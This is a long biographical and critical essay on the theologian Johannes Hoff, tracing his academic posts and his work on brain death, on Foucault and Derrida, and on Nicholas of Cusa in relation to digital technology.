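# Johannes Hoff: Career and Work of a Catholic Theologian, from Tübingen to Innsbruck

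## Training, posts and affiliations

Johannes Hoff (born in Trier on 15 December 1962) is a German Catholic theologian and philosopher. Since 1 September 2020 he has been professor of dogmatic theology at the University of Innsbruck in Austria. Dogmatic theology sets out and interprets the teachings of the Church. Hoff first reached a wider readership with his work on Nicholas of Cusa, a fifteenth-century cardinal and philosopher. Much of his recent writing concerns how digital technology, including AI, affects human beings.

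Hoff, a professor of dogmatics, is read on AI because his subject includes what Christians teach about the human person. In *Verteidigung des Heiligen* ("Defence of the Sacred"), Hoff (2021) looks largely to pre-modern theology and spiritual practice for the capacities that set people apart from "probabilistic calculating machines". According to the University of Innsbruck's *Personal Information of Johannes Hoff*, he aims in his teaching to prepare students and colleagues for the digital revolution and to introduce them to the English-language theology of the past thirty years that has gone back to older Christian sources.

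His audience is mainly in churches and universities. The University of Innsbruck's *Johannes Hoff's Further Activities* lists a lecture to the Archbishops' Council of the Church of England in June 2023 and another, on human dignity in the age of AI, at a Rome conference in October 2025. Most of his other invitations came from theology faculties, Catholic academies and conferences on religion. In August and September 2025 he also refereed an article, "Altman's Wager and the Church of AI", for *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine.

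He is easy to confuse with Gregor Maria Hoff, another German Catholic theologian with a post in Austria. The entry *Hoff, Gregor Maria 1964-* in RelBib, a bibliography of religious studies, gives his birthplace as Mönchengladbach and his university as Salzburg. It also lists a recent publication on AI and ethics, so subject alone does not distinguish the two men.

### Tübingen and Bonn

Hoff spent a year learning Latin, Greek and Hebrew at a language college in Ehingen on the Danube before he began at Tübingen in 1985. The European Forum Alpbach's *Ph.D. Johannes HOFF*, a speaker's profile from his London years, has the fullest account of his later studies. He took a first degree in theology in 1987, moved to Bonn for a year, took a first degree in philosophy in 1988 and returned to Tübingen, where he completed the theology diploma in 1991 and a master's degree in philosophy in 1992. The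 Cusanuswerk, a Catholic foundation for gifted students, supported him from 1988 and then gave him a doctoral grant until 1995.

In 1991 and 1992 he also worked as a student assistant at Tübingen's Centre for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities. The post was junior and proves little by itself, but it fits the subject of his first book, *Wann ist der Mensch tot?* ("When Is a Human Being Dead?"), a volume on brain death produced with Jürgen in der Schmitten. The book won a "science book of the year" award in 1994, five years before Hoff had a doctorate.

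From 1995 to 2006 he worked in Tübingen's department of fundamental theology, the study of whether and how reason can justify Christian belief. He was a research fellow until 2000 and then an assistant, roughly a junior lecturer. Michael Eckert held the chair. (The University of Innsbruck's invitation to Hoff's inaugural lecture, *Einladung zur Antrittsvorlesung von Univ.-Prof. Dr. Johannes N. Hoff* (2022), misprints his name as "Eckhart".) Hoff gained his doctorate in 1999 with a dissertation on theology after Foucault and Derrida. In 2006 he completed his habilitation with a thesis on Cusa's philosophical mysticism. Universities in German-speaking countries traditionally require this post-doctoral qualification of professors. Hoff then became an adjunct professor at Tübingen, still without a chair of his own.

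In the preface to *Verteidigung des Heiligen*, Hoff thanks three teachers from these years: Eckert, the philosopher Manfred Frank and the dogmatic theologian Peter Hünermann. He writes that they introduced him to German-language theology and philosophy and taught him to think through its basic assumptions rigorously. He has since rejected many of those assumptions. He considers the belief that people are "autonomous subjects" fundamental to the continental European tradition, and in the same preface he calls it a disastrous simplification. One section of the book is headed "The obsolescence of formalist discourses of justification", which is surprising given that Hoff had spent eleven years in a department of fundamental theology.

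### Wales

In 2007 Hoff moved to the University of Wales, Lampeter, as senior lecturer in systematic theology and philosophy. (Systematic theology includes dogmatics.) From 2009 to 2011 he directed a distance-learning master's programme there. Lampeter became part of the University of Wales Trinity Saint David, and in 2011 Hoff became the new university's professor of philosophical theology. He spent part of his first two years in that chair on research leave in Trier and Tübingen.

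The University of Innsbruck's invitation describes this period only as a full professorship in Wales lasting until 2013. The European Forum Alpbach profile is the better source because it gives year-by-year detail, separating Hoff's four years as senior lecturer from his two as professor.

The move affected Hoff's thinking at least as much as his rank. He credits his colleagues abroad with introducing him, over twelve years, to philosophy and theology in English. He names many of them, including the theologians Simon Oliver and John Milbank, as well as Catherine Pickstock, Peter Hampson, Andreas Andreopoulos and the writer Rupert Shortt. Milbank and Pickstock are the central figures of Radical Orthodoxy, a British theological movement that draws on pre-modern Christian sources to criticise secular modernity. Hampson became Hoff's co-author. In 2008 Hoff also joined the editorial board of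 *Studia Traditionis Theologiae*, a Brepols book series, and began to review applications for the AHRC, the British public funder of humanities research.

### Heythrop College and its closure

Hoff became professor of systematic and philosophical theology at Heythrop College, London, in 2013. Heythrop was a Jesuit foundation with origins in seventeenth-century Louvain, and from 1971 it was also a college of the University of London, specialising in philosophy and theology. Its Bellarmine Institute housed the ecclesiastical faculties, which teach under Church law. Hoff received his canonical mission (the Church's authorisation to teach theology in its name) at the institute in 2015.

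That same year, on 26 June 2015, the governors announced that the college would close. It had about 660 students and 90 staff at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Heythrop College to end in 'current form' and leave University of London*. The Tablet's *Closure of Heythrop puts Jesuit mission and 91 jobs at risk* reported that a year of talks about saving the college through a merger with St Mary's University in Twickenham had failed, and that it could no longer afford to run as an autonomous institution.

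The Jesuit trustees explained the finances in a statement, *Heythrop and the Intellectual Apostolate*, published by Independent Catholic News. They said that changes in British higher education funding had raised costs, that small specialist colleges bore more than their share, and that theology was especially exposed. The British Jesuits, as funders of last resort, judged that they could not cover the shortfall indefinitely without harming their other work.

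A second attempt to rescue Heythrop, with the University of Roehampton, failed in 2016. The trustees said that outside partners, whom they did not name, could not offer enough support. The Catholic Herald's *Theologians call for Heythrop to be saved* reported that the talks broke down over concerns about the Bellarmine Institute, the part of Heythrop that held Hoff's canonical mission. The college stopped teaching at the end of the 2017–18 academic year. Tilby (2018), in *Heythrop's closure leaves a gap*, regretted the loss of a place where serving clergy could take a master's degree in spirituality, liturgy or philosophy.

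The University of Innsbruck dates Hoff's London chair from 2013 to 2018. His post almost certainly ended because the college did.

### From 2018 to 2020

Published accounts of his career list no salaried post between Heythrop and Innsbruck, but he continued to publish and speak in public. The University of Innsbruck's list of his publications includes a long essay on Cusa's political theology and an article in the journal *New Blackfriars* that reconsiders Luther and the age of print from a "post-digital" standpoint, both from 2018, and a 2019 chapter on the French Jesuit Michel de Certeau. In September 2019 he spoke at a conference on "Trinitarian ontologies" in Cambridge. The next month, according to the university, he sat on a panel in Stuttgart and talked about science and spirituality on German national radio.

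Hoff's main occupation was probably a book that began as the introduction to "Magic Machines", an English work still unpublished in 2021. When he expected to return to the German-speaking world, he began drafting the introduction in German, partly as lectures, and around 2019 he decided to turn it into a small separate volume. It became the largest publishing project of his research life, and he describes it as the document of his return.

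### The Innsbruck chair

The University of Innsbruck advertised a permanent professorship in dogmatics (*Ausschreibung der Stelle einer/eines Universitätsprofessorin/Universitätsprofessors für Dogmatik*) with an application deadline of 28 May 2018, when Heythrop was in its last months. The university wanted a doctorate in Catholic theology, a habilitation or its equivalent, and research that would connect with the faculty's centre for the study of religion, violence, communication and world order. The appointment was to begin on 1 October 2019, but Hoff started eleven months later.

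Some profiles describe Hoff as "succeeding Karl Rahner", including *Professor Johannes Hoff*, a page from St Edmund's College, Cambridge, with which he has been associated. Rahner, who died in 1984, was a German Jesuit, an expert adviser at the Second Vatican Council, and among the most influential Catholic theologians of the twentieth century. According to the Karl Rahner Society's chronology, he taught at Innsbruck from 1937 until the Nazis expelled the Jesuits in 1939, and again from 1948 to 1964, when he left for Munich. Hoff arrived at Innsbruck fifty-six years after Rahner left, so the phrase can only refer to the history of the chair, or more loosely to the subject and the faculty.

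Hoff's immediate predecessor was almost certainly Józef Niewiadomski, a Polish-born priest and former dean of the faculty. The University of Innsbruck's *Józef Niewiadomski* gives his retirement date as 1 October 2019, the date from which the university had advertised the vacancy. Innsbruck's other professor of dogmatics at the time, Roman Siebenrock, can be ruled out because he had held his post since 2006 and gave his farewell lecture only in 2022.

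Tracing the succession further back is harder. Niewiadomski became professor at Innsbruck in 1996, according to the University of Innsbruck's *Einladung zur Abschiedsvorlesung von Univ.-Prof. Dr. Józef Niewiadomski* (2018). He had earlier been an assistant in dogmatics there and had worked closely with the Swiss Jesuit Raymund Schwager, who developed a "dramatic" theology in exchange with the French theorist of violence René Girard. Schwager and Niewiadomski cannot have held the same chair in turn, so the succession did not run from Rahner through Schwager and Niewiadomski to Hoff. Schwager held his own professorship from 1977 to 2004, according to the University of Innsbruck's *Raymund Schwager SJ*, and he and Niewiadomski were professors at the same time for eight years.

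Hoff gave his inaugural lecture, "I Am My Remembering: Eternal Life in the Age of the Digital Transformation", on 3 June 2022, nearly two years into the job. Since September 2023 he has led a project on embodiment with the theologian Enrico Grube, with money from the Austrian Science Fund. He is also deputy head of his department, as the University of Innsbruck's *Persons of the Department of Systematic Theology* shows.

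### Other affiliations

Hoff's link with Cambridge is through the Von Hügel Institute, a centre for research on Catholic thought and contemporary society at St Edmund's College. Sources give three different starting dates for his role. Innsbruck's 2022 invitation lists him as Senior Research Associate since 2018, while the university's research record dates the role from 2020. The Von Hügel Institute (2019) announced at the time that he would start on 1 October 2019, for three years, in a group of new associates that also included Rupert Shortt. The institute's announcement is the most reliable source for the date.

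The University of Innsbruck lists Hoff as a Senior Research Associate until 2025 and as an affiliate member since then. The 2025 end date implies that the role was extended at least once beyond the original three years. Profiles that still call him Senior Research Associate, including one in the Von Hügel Institute's directory, are out of date.

He is also an honorary professor in the department of theology and religion at Durham University. He held this title by 2022, but its starting date is uncertain. The 2022 invitation gives "since 2018" for both Durham and the Von Hügel Institute in Cambridge, and the year is wrong for the institute. In 2019 the institute introduced him as an honorary professor at Nottingham and did not mention Durham.

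Hoff has no post at the Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU), but he collaborates on research with its Institute for Information Systems and Society. His wife, Sarah Spiekermann-Hoff, a specialist in digital ethics, has headed the institute since 2009, according to WU Vienna's *Setting limits for artificial intelligence*. The couple worked together publicly before he took his chair in Innsbruck. They appeared on a panel in Austria in February 2015. Hoff gave a TEDx talk in London, "The Race against the Machine", in October 2016, and in 2017 the couple joined Hampson and two philosophers of technology in a newspaper article against transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. Hoff was therefore addressing the general public about technology while he still taught at Heythrop, well before the 2021 book.

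Both of them belonged to the Science and Ethics for Happiness and Well-being project. GESDA's *Sarah Spiekermann* describes it as a joint venture of the Pontifical Academies of Sciences and Social Sciences and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Solutions Network. The American economist Jeffrey Sachs convened the research group. Hoff was a member from 2020 to 2022 and spoke on philosophical wisdom and well-being at its concluding meeting in Rome in October 2022.

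His most recent affiliation is with The Future Foundation, which he joined on 30 October 2024. He gave a talk on the "post-digital" education system at the foundation's third meeting, in Innsbruck in April 2026.

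## Early work: brain death, Foucault and Derrida

Hoff's first two books share the idea that other people's bodies and words make a claim on us before we have understood them. The first, *Wann ist der Mensch tot?* (1994, enlarged in 1995), is a collection on brain death that he edited with the physician Jürgen in der Schmitten. The second, *Spiritualität und Sprachverlust* ("Spirituality and the Loss of Language", 1999), is his dissertation.

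According to the University of Innsbruck, Rita Süssmuth, then president of the Bundestag, wrote the preface to the 1994 collection. Germany had no transplant law yet, and the Bundestag would have to write one.

### A new definition of death

Under the brain death criterion, a person is dead once the cerebrum, cerebellum and brainstem have permanently stopped working, even if a ventilator keeps the heart beating. Nobody had seen such a patient before ventilators, because an injury that severe also stops the patient's breathing.

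In *Kritik der «Hirntod»-Konzeption*, the main chapter of their book, Hoff and in der Schmitten trace the brain-death criterion to a committee that met at Harvard Medical School in 1968. The committee gave two reasons for a new definition of death: the condition of patients who met the criterion was a heavy burden on them, their families and the hospitals, and the old criteria could cause disputes over obtaining organs. Neither is a reason to believe that the patients are dead. Redefining death resolved two difficulties, since doctors at the time were afraid that switching off a ventilator amounted to killing, and surgeons wanted fresh organs.

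The committee cited one moral authority, a 1957 address by Pope Pius XII, for the view that doctors determine the moment of death. Hoff and in der Schmitten checked the address and found that the committee had left out an awkward passage, in which Pius allowed the view that human life continues as long as the vital functions are evident, even with artificial help. The two editors do not cite him as an authority against the brain-death criterion, which came after his death. They also concede that a definition introduced for practical reasons can still be correct.

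### Dying but not dead

Better reasons came later. Stoecker, in *Der Hirntod aus ethischer Sicht*, sets out the usual official defence in three steps:

1. The brain is the control centre that joins the body's processes into a whole.
2. When the organism no longer functions as a whole, the human being is dead.
3. Brain-dead people are therefore dead.

Hoff and in der Schmitten accept step 2, as did the German Medical Association's scientific advisory board, so the dispute is about step 1. In *Die Frage nach den Grenzen* (1998), Hoff quotes the board's 1993 statement that death is the end of the organism in its functional wholeness.

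Defenders of the brain-death criterion already agreed that a patient can lose a part and remain a whole. Nobody calls a patient dead because a pacemaker or a heart-lung machine has replaced a vital function, and the editors ask why the brainstem should be the exception. They define a living system as one that maintains its own order and responds to outside events according to its own inner state. A cold virus, for example, affects a weak immune system more than a strong one, and does not affect a heap of sand at all. By this test a ventilated brain-dead body is alive, though barely. Its spinal cord, metabolism and immune system still work, and its organs still interact through the blood. Its tissues also still use the oxygen that the ventilator supplies, which the ventilator cannot make them do.

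Hoff and in der Schmitten also use a case constructed by critics of the criterion, in which a conscious patient has lost only the brainstem centres that regulate breathing and circulation. If that loss meant the organism no longer functioned as a whole, the patient would be dead while still answering questions. If defenders reply that this patient is conscious and a brain-dead one is not, they make consciousness the test of life, and people in a permanent vegetative state, who breathe unaided, would be dead too. The German churches and the Medical Association rejected that conclusion. Hoff and in der Schmitten accuse the defenders of switching between the arguments from bodily integration and from consciousness whenever one leads to a conclusion they don't want to accept.

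They conclude that a brain-dead patient is dying but not yet dead. This does not oblige doctors to ventilate such patients indefinitely, because continuing treatment requires a justification, which no longer exists once there is no hope of recovery. They propose diagnosing death by irreversible circulatory arrest, the earliest reliable sign that organs and organism have stopped sustaining each other.

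The weak point of the editors' definition is that it treats any remaining integration as enough for life. The medical ethicist Christiane Woopen, interviewed in the Rheinisches Ärzteblatt, also looks to integrating processes of the whole organism, but does not count every surviving function as one. The editors' threshold rests at least as much on a moral premise, that one should presume life when in doubt, as on systems theory.

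### The Erlangen pregnancy

In October 1992, doctors in Erlangen diagnosed brain death in Marion Ploch, who had been in a road accident in the third month of pregnancy. They signed her death certificate, and soon afterwards decided to continue intensive care for the five months the pregnancy still needed. They told critics that success was more likely than failure. Hoff and in der Schmitten published their first joint article, "TOT?" ("Dead?"), in *Die Zeit* on 13 November, while Ploch was still on the ventilator. She miscarried a few days later.

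Hoff and in der Schmitten ask how doctors can plan a five-month treatment and a birth for a patient whom they have just declared a corpse. One prominent neurologist had described the brain-dead body as a collection of organs with no meaningful purpose left. The miscarriage does little to weaken their argument, because they needed to show only that the body had not stopped functioning as a whole when the brain failed, and a few weeks are enough to show that. Hoff and in der Schmitten also cite a 1982 report of a brain-dead man whose vital functions doctors maintained for 68 days.

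The criterion is harder to defend for those who, like Bonelli in *Der Status des Hirntoten*, hold that the loss of vital functions and the decay of the organism follow brain death directly. Later evidence also counts against this view. Der Standard (2012) reported that brain-dead women on ventilators can carry pregnancies to birth, and that the US President's Council on Bioethics had reopened the question four years earlier. Most of the council still kept the criterion, but they gave up integration as its basis. They argued instead that a living organism must itself act on its surroundings, above all through the drive to breathe. The editors' attack on step 1 has therefore held up much better than their demand to abandon brain death as a criterion.

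### Against a "seat of consciousness"

Bonelli's second argument is that brain death also destroys the patient's identity. Many people find this more convincing than arguments about integration, since whatever made someone a person seems to be lost with the brain. Hoff (1995) takes up that intuition in *Vom »Sitz des Bewußtseins«*.

Hoff begins by separating consciousness from its expressions. Brain researchers link brain states to what people report or show, so when someone can no longer do either, they have nothing to link those states to. Hoff compares studying consciousness in its silence to switching on the light to see how a room looks in the dark. A diagnosis of brain death therefore guarantees only the absence of expressions of consciousness. He considers it undecidable whether brain-dead patients feel anything.

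If behaviour settled the matter, he adds, we would have to grant "mental qualities" to humanlike automata, since machines can in principle carry out the behaviour typical of consciousness. (He wrote this in 1995, in an essay about transplants.)

Hoff draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein and the French-Jewish philosopher Emmanuel Levinas to explain how we recognise another person. For Wittgenstein, I already treat my friend as someone who has a soul, rather than holding the opinion that he has one. Levinas called the other person's vulnerable presence the "face", and found in it a command not to kill. Hoff locates this command in the lived body (*Leib*), the body as we experience it, as opposed to the measurable object (*Körper*). His practical rule is that we must recognise a human being as a person for as long as we can experience them as living.

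One objection is that experience misleads, and that a ventilated patient's warm skin proves nothing. Hoff quotes nurses who went on talking to brain-dead patients, but he refuses to base ethics on their feelings. He compares the difference between persons and things to the difference between light and warmth. In physics, both are only radiation of different frequencies, yet nobody thinks we made the difference up. The comparison shows that a distinction can be valid without being based on a measurement, but not whether a brain-dead patient is a person or a thing. On that question, Hoff relies on how such patients look and respond.

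Like Hoff, his opponents rely on more than physiology. Huxel discusses the Protestant ethicist Hartmut Kreß, who supports the brain-death criterion partly because it fits the Western image of the human being. She points out that such cultural premises are not self-evident.

### Organ donation and the 1997 law

If the donor is alive, removing the heart, liver or lungs kills the donor. Hoff and in der Schmitten accept this and class the operation as killing on request, a crime under German law, so lawmakers would have to create an exception. Only donors could consent, in advance and knowing that they would be alive during the operation. Relatives could testify to a donor's wishes but could not decide in the donor's place, and silence would never count as consent.

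The editors consider a ban neither enforceable nor desirable. But in the same chapter they write that killing a person can never be justified, even at the person's own request. They admit that the conflict is insoluble and suggest looking for a legal compromise like the one on abortion. This is candid, but it leaves them defending a practice that their own principle forbids.

In *Hirntod*, Oduncu blames the long delay of a German transplant law on an emotional debate that mixed unexamined ethical objections with medicine. The law that the Bundestag passed in 1997 required doctors to establish, before taking organs after death, both that the donor was dead and that the cerebrum, cerebellum and brainstem had irreversibly lost all function. Parliament thus avoided stating that brain death *is* death, although in practice the law treats brain-dead donors as dead. The law also let relatives decide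 if the donor had left no instructions, which Hoff and in der Schmitten had opposed.

The argument continued in the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Hirntod und Entscheidung zur Organspende* (2015), which describes deep uncertainty among potential donors, relatives and even patients waiting for organs. A minority of the council came close to the editors' position, holding that brain-dead people are not yet dead but that surgeons may take their organs with consent.

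### When speech about God loses its hold

By 1994 Hoff was already applying French philosophy to organ transplantation. In the brain death chapter, he and in der Schmitten call the criterion "logocentric", Jacques Derrida's term for the Western habit of ranking pure meaning above the material signs that carry it. They argue that under this criterion a patient is declared dead on the basis of a flat EEG and an expert's verdict, while the signs of the dying body are disregarded.

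Jacques Derrida (1930–2004) is known for deconstruction, a way of reading that shows how texts depend on what their authors exclude or cannot control. Michel Foucault (1926–1984) studied how institutions such as clinics and prisons shape what counts as knowledge and who may speak. In his last years he turned to how people in antiquity shaped themselves. The historian Michel de Certeau (1925–1986), a Jesuit and a friend of Foucault's, wrote about mystics who had to find new ways of speaking when the Church's language was no longer enough for them.

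The "loss of language" in the title of Hoff's *Spiritualität und Sprachverlust* (1999) means that Christians still have their words, but the way of life in which those words had force has weakened. The book's library record lists the question of God, sacrifice, Christ and the Church among its topics. In *Erosion der Gottesrede und christliche Spiritualität*, a three-part article from the same year, Hoff reads Foucault and Certeau as witnesses to a break around the turn of the twentieth century. He borrows an image from Certeau, in which we see the hand strike before we hear the blow, and understanding always comes too late. On this view, theologians cannot repair speech about God just by explaining it better.

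In *Auf schwankendem Boden* (2005), Hoff calls the word "postmodern" misleading and prefers the sociological term "post-traditional society" for societies in which traditions survive but are no longer taken for granted.

### Spirituality as a change in the subject

Foucault's late work gave Hoff a way to describe what explanation leaves out. Valentin (2022), in the review *Hoff, Johannes*, quotes the definition of spirituality that Hoff still used in 2021, which describes it as a movement of the subject and its soul that gives the subject access to truth and changes its being. On this view, people must change before they can reach the truth, and reaching it changes them further. Foucault contrasted this with philosophy since Descartes, in which anyone who follows the right method can know the truth and remain the same person.

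Foucault used the term "technologies of the self" for practices through which people change themselves, such as meditation and confession. A penitent who examines her conscience every week reports facts about herself, but over the years she also learns to notice things she used to miss. Hoff later used this idea to argue against reducing the mind to data processing.

Hoff takes from Foucault the link between speech, power and practice. Derrida helps him argue that signs address us before we master their meaning. Certeau shows him that Christian speech has lost its secure basis before, and that mystics found ways to continue it.

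Hoff's essays of the next decade apply this to particular subjects. In "The Disappearance of the Body" (2000), he criticised a "rage to understand" in the liturgy. In 2002 he approached the concept of revelation through Derrida's reading of the Book of Revelation. In that book, the message passes from God to Christ, to an angel and then to John, who writes it down for the churches, and Derrida asked who is speaking at any given point. This is a difficulty for a theologian, since revelation is supposed to have a known sender. In 2004 Hoff used deconstruction to re-examine negative theology, the tradition that approaches God by denying that human concepts fit him.

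### Objections to the French sources

Foucault is an odd ally for a Catholic because he described confession as a technique of power through which pastors made people obedient, and his last studies dealt only with pre-Christian Greek and Roman texts. In the last part of *Erosion der Gottesrede*, Hoff replies that this choice of texts was not a rejection of Christianity, since Foucault knew that Christians too had developed an "aesthetics of existence", a deliberate shaping of one's life. Voigt supports this reading in *Genealogie der Lebensführung* (2007). He writes that theologians mostly know Foucault as the thinker of the "death of the subject", although his real interest was how individuals conduct their lives. These arguments do not answer Foucault's suspicion of pastors, which a theology of spiritual guidance would have to address.

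John Milbank of Radical Orthodoxy raises a broader objection. He has long argued that Foucault and Derrida follow Nietzsche in treating conflict as basic to reality, and that Christians should tell a better story than these nihilists instead of borrowing from them. Hoff worked closely with Milbank's circle in Britain but kept using his French sources. According to Valentin, he replies that the modern world which Radical Orthodoxy wants to out-narrate also produced the ethics of Levinas and Derrida, with its respect for the otherness of other people. This reply defends Derrida well, but it is weaker for Foucault, whose ethics starts from care of the self.

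German theologians who want an ultimate rational foundation for faith raise a different objection. If all speech depends on practices and power, they ask, why prefer Christian practices to any others? Hoff entered this dispute in a 2001 essay on fundamental theology "between deconstruction" and the search for first principles. His 1995 essay had already offered a partial answer, which is that philosophy can uncover what we presuppose whenever we meet another person. This may be enough to ground respect for persons, but it does not lead to the Christian God. By 2005 he was also drawing on an older source, Nicholas of Cusa, whom he reads together with Derrida and Certeau in *Philosophie als performative Praktik*.

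## Nicholas of Cusa and the path to digital technology

Nicholas of Cusa (1401–1464) came from Kues on the Moselle, downstream from Hoff's native Trier, and became a bishop and cardinal. He is best known for learned ignorance, the idea that people come closest to the truth about God by understanding why they cannot grasp it. We know finite things by comparing them with one another, but we cannot measure the infinite by anything finite. Cusa held that opposites coincide in God, and he illustrated this with geometry. The larger a circle is, the less its edge curves, so the edge of an infinite circle would be a straight line.

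Oakes's *The Analogical Turn* introduces a 2015 symposium on Hoff's 2013 book of the same name. John Betz, Michael Moore, Matthew Moser and Daniel O'Connell each reviewed the book for the forum *Syndicate*, and Hoff replied to all four. In one reply, Hoff says he had been looking for an alternative to Descartes's straight-line reasoning since his first publications on Foucault, Levinas and Derrida, and found it in Cusa.

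### The 2007 thesis

The title of Hoff's habilitation thesis, *Kontingenz, Berührung, Überschreitung* (2007), means roughly "Contingency, Touch, Crossing Over". The word "contingency" goes back to the Latin for touching, and Hoff spends almost sixty pages on problems such as the point where a straight line touches a circle. Cusa thought nobody could describe this point exactly by comparing lengths and angles. Hoff's subject is the philosophical preparation for Christian mysticism, and the mystic similarly touches God without being able to measure him.

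Hoff also argues that Cusa's account of knowledge rules out a firm border between philosophy and theology. If the power to think is a gift from God, a philosopher who reasons well is already responding to God.

Hoff's opponent on method was Kurt Flasch, a German historian of medieval philosophy. Flasch disliked scholars who use Cusa to decorate modern life, and recommended examining past thinkers from a respectful distance, as if in glass coffins. Hoff shares the dislike but considers Flasch's approach a capitulation. He wants past thinkers to speak again, so he reads Cusa in the light of developments that Cusa could not have foreseen. He admits that this may produce a portrait in which Cusa would not have recognised himself, and several critics thought Hoff's next book had done so.

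### Analogy against univocity

A word is univocal when it has the same sense in every use, and equivocal when its senses are unrelated, like the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money. Analogy lies between the two. We call both a person and a diet "healthy" in different senses, but the diet is healthy because it makes people healthy. In the analogical view, words such as "being" and "good" apply to God and creatures in different but related senses.

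In *The Analogical Turn*, Hoff (2013) extends this from speech about God to modern culture. He thinks scientific rationalists want everything to have a single fixed meaning, while postmodern culture treats meaning as a game without rules. In a short German restatement of the book's theses, Hoff writes that we have always lived in the blurred space between these extremes, and that we can understand even things we cannot formalise, digitise or repeat under controlled conditions.

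Cusa's favourite illustration of our knowledge of the world was a polygon inscribed in a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1, a polygon with six equal sides has a perimeter of 6, and one with 96 equal sides has a perimeter of about 6.2821, while the circle's circumference is about 6.2832. Adding sides brings the polygon closer to the circle, but it never becomes one. Cusa held that only God is fully identical with himself, so even our best measurements of created things remain conjectures.

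A modern mathematician would answer that the series of polygons has an exact limit, which is the circumference. Hoff maintains that Cusa had the better arguments and refers readers to his own 2007 thesis for them. Hoff's claim is more plausible for physical things, which never match a mathematical circle, than for the circle itself. The historian Moore also points out that Cusa considered mathematics the only certain knowledge we have. Cusa therefore did not oppose calculation. This is compatible with Hoff's argument, which relies only on the claim that calculation never fully captures what it describes.

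If proof and measurement always fall short, Hoff thinks praise has to guide us. First Things' *Doxological knowing* quotes his view that genuine praise judges a thing to be good because it makes us wonder, before we have thought about what we are doing. In the symposium, Hoff gives the example of pressing the Like button on Facebook, an act of praise that nearly always comes before reflection. Scientists do something similar when they decide which of countless true statements deserve their attention. People can also praise the wrong things, which Cusa called idolatry, so Hoff considers training our attention part of the search for truth. He returned to the subject in a 2020 article on digital metrics and "policies of praise", according to the University of Innsbruck.

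### The icon and the perspective picture

In 1453 Cusa sent the Benedictine monks of Tegernsee, in Bavaria, a short book titled *De visione Dei* ("On the Vision of God"). He included a painting of a face whose eyes seem to follow the viewer, and instructions for an experiment. The monks hang the picture on a north wall and stand around it at the same distance. Each finds that the face seems to look only at him. One monk then walks from east to west with his eyes on the picture, and the gaze follows him all the way, although he knows that the painting has not moved. A second monk walks in the opposite direction. When the two meet, each tells the other that the gaze followed him.

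Neither monk could have discovered this alone, because from any one place the gaze seems to follow a single person. Each learns otherwise only by believing his brother. Cusa compares this with God, who attends to every creature as if there were no other, and to all of them at once, without moving. The title phrase "the vision of God" can mean either our seeing God or God's seeing us. Hoff takes the two together, reading our ability to see God as "a mode of participation in God's loving seeing".

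Eighteen years earlier, the Italian architect and priest Leon Battista Alberti had set out the rules of linear perspective in *De pictura*. The painter imagines straight lines running from one eye to every point of a scene, and treats the picture as a window that cuts through them. Lines that run directly away from the viewer, such as the joints of a tiled floor, meet in the picture at a vanishing point opposite that eye. The construction is strictly correct from only one position, which two people cannot occupy at the same time.

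Hoff considers this arrangement a turning point in European thought. The vanishing point mirrors the viewer's eye, which makes the viewer a "sovereign observer" who seems to control the space in the picture. Viewers of the icon, by contrast, find themselves observed and need other people to understand what is happening. Hoff therefore sees in Cusa a path into the modern age that Europe did not take.

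The optical contrast between Cusa and Alberti is less clear than Hoff needs it to be. A flat portrait whose eyes look straight out will seem to follow people around a room even if the artist painted the background in perfect perspective. The two cases differ mainly in what the viewers do. Cusa's monks move about, compare what they see and have to trust one another, while Alberti's viewer can stand still and alone.

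Moser worries that in this part of the book Christ, whose face the icon shows, may have become a principle that solves a philosophical problem instead of a person whom believers meet in word and sacrament. "Hoff's Cusa reflects but he does not pray," he writes. Hoff answers with Pier Paolo Pasolini's film *The Gospel According to St. Matthew* (1964), in which the audience grasps the agony of the crucifixion through the face of Jesus's mother. He prefers it to Mel Gibson's *The Passion of the Christ* because Pasolini lets us find Christ through the faces of his witnesses. This is a good answer about images, but Moser had also asked for an account of actual liturgy, and for that Hoff refers him to other essays.

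### From painted to virtual space

About two centuries after Alberti, Descartes described bodies as extended things that equations can represent completely. Hoff thinks Renaissance painters had made this idea believable by accustoming people to a space constructed mathematically around a single eye. He follows Martin Heidegger, who called modernity the age of the world picture, but adds the correction that modern thinkers replaced a space of face-to-face encounters with a picture, rather than exchanging a narrow medieval picture of the world for a wider one.

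A virtual reality headset illustrates what Hoff means by the "digital universe of Descartes and Leibniz". The computer calculates a perspective view for the wearer's eyes and recalculates it whenever the head turns. Unlike the viewer in Alberti's account of perspective, the wearer can walk around, but the computer still constructs everything from the wearer's viewpoint and shows only what it can compute. By 2015 Hoff had also extended his history of space to the cinema, in an essay that runs from Cusa to Alfred Hitchcock.

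Moore took this for nostalgia. He described the "misty space" between Hoff's extremes as "the world unplugged", and reminded Hoff that liberal modernity had also given people public libraries and a degree of personal safety. Moser asked whether we should now undo six hundred years of history, including indoor plumbing. Hoff, a little stung, counted twelve uses of "misty space" and related phrases in his book of more than 100,000 words, against nine in Moore's 3,000-word review. He replied that he did not want to unplug the world. He wanted people to use digital tools like augmented reality devices, which add to our perception of the world without replacing it.

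The same reply contains his shortest argument about computers, that nobody can digitise a circle because a screen shows only small square pixels. This proves little as it stands, since a computer can also store a circle exactly, as an equation. Hoff's real target is the Google engineer Ray Kurzweil's hope of uploading human intelligence to a machine. To answer Kurzweil, he needs to show that a living person, unlike a circle, has no complete formula. Cusa's account of individuals supports this claim, but only for readers who accept Cusa's metaphysics.

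### The case against the Franciscans

Hoff's history traces the picture to painters and the concepts to Franciscan theologians. John Duns Scotus (about 1265–1308) taught that "being" has the same sense when applied to God and to creatures. He argued that a person can be certain that God is a being while doubting whether God is finite or infinite, so the concept of being must be neutral between the two. Without such a concept, he thought, nobody could reason from creatures to God. Hoff objects that a shared concept of being makes God one entity among others, which believers include in their picture of the world and atheists leave out.

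Hoff also takes an argument about causes from the French historian Jacob Schmutz. In an older model, a higher cause flows into a lower one and enables it to act, so God's light and human thinking do not compete. The Franciscans, he says, came to imagine two causes working side by side, like two horses pulling a cart, so that whatever one does, the other need not do. On this view, Scotus stressed the senses at the expense of divine illumination, and William of Ockham, a Franciscan of the next generation, went further in the same direction.

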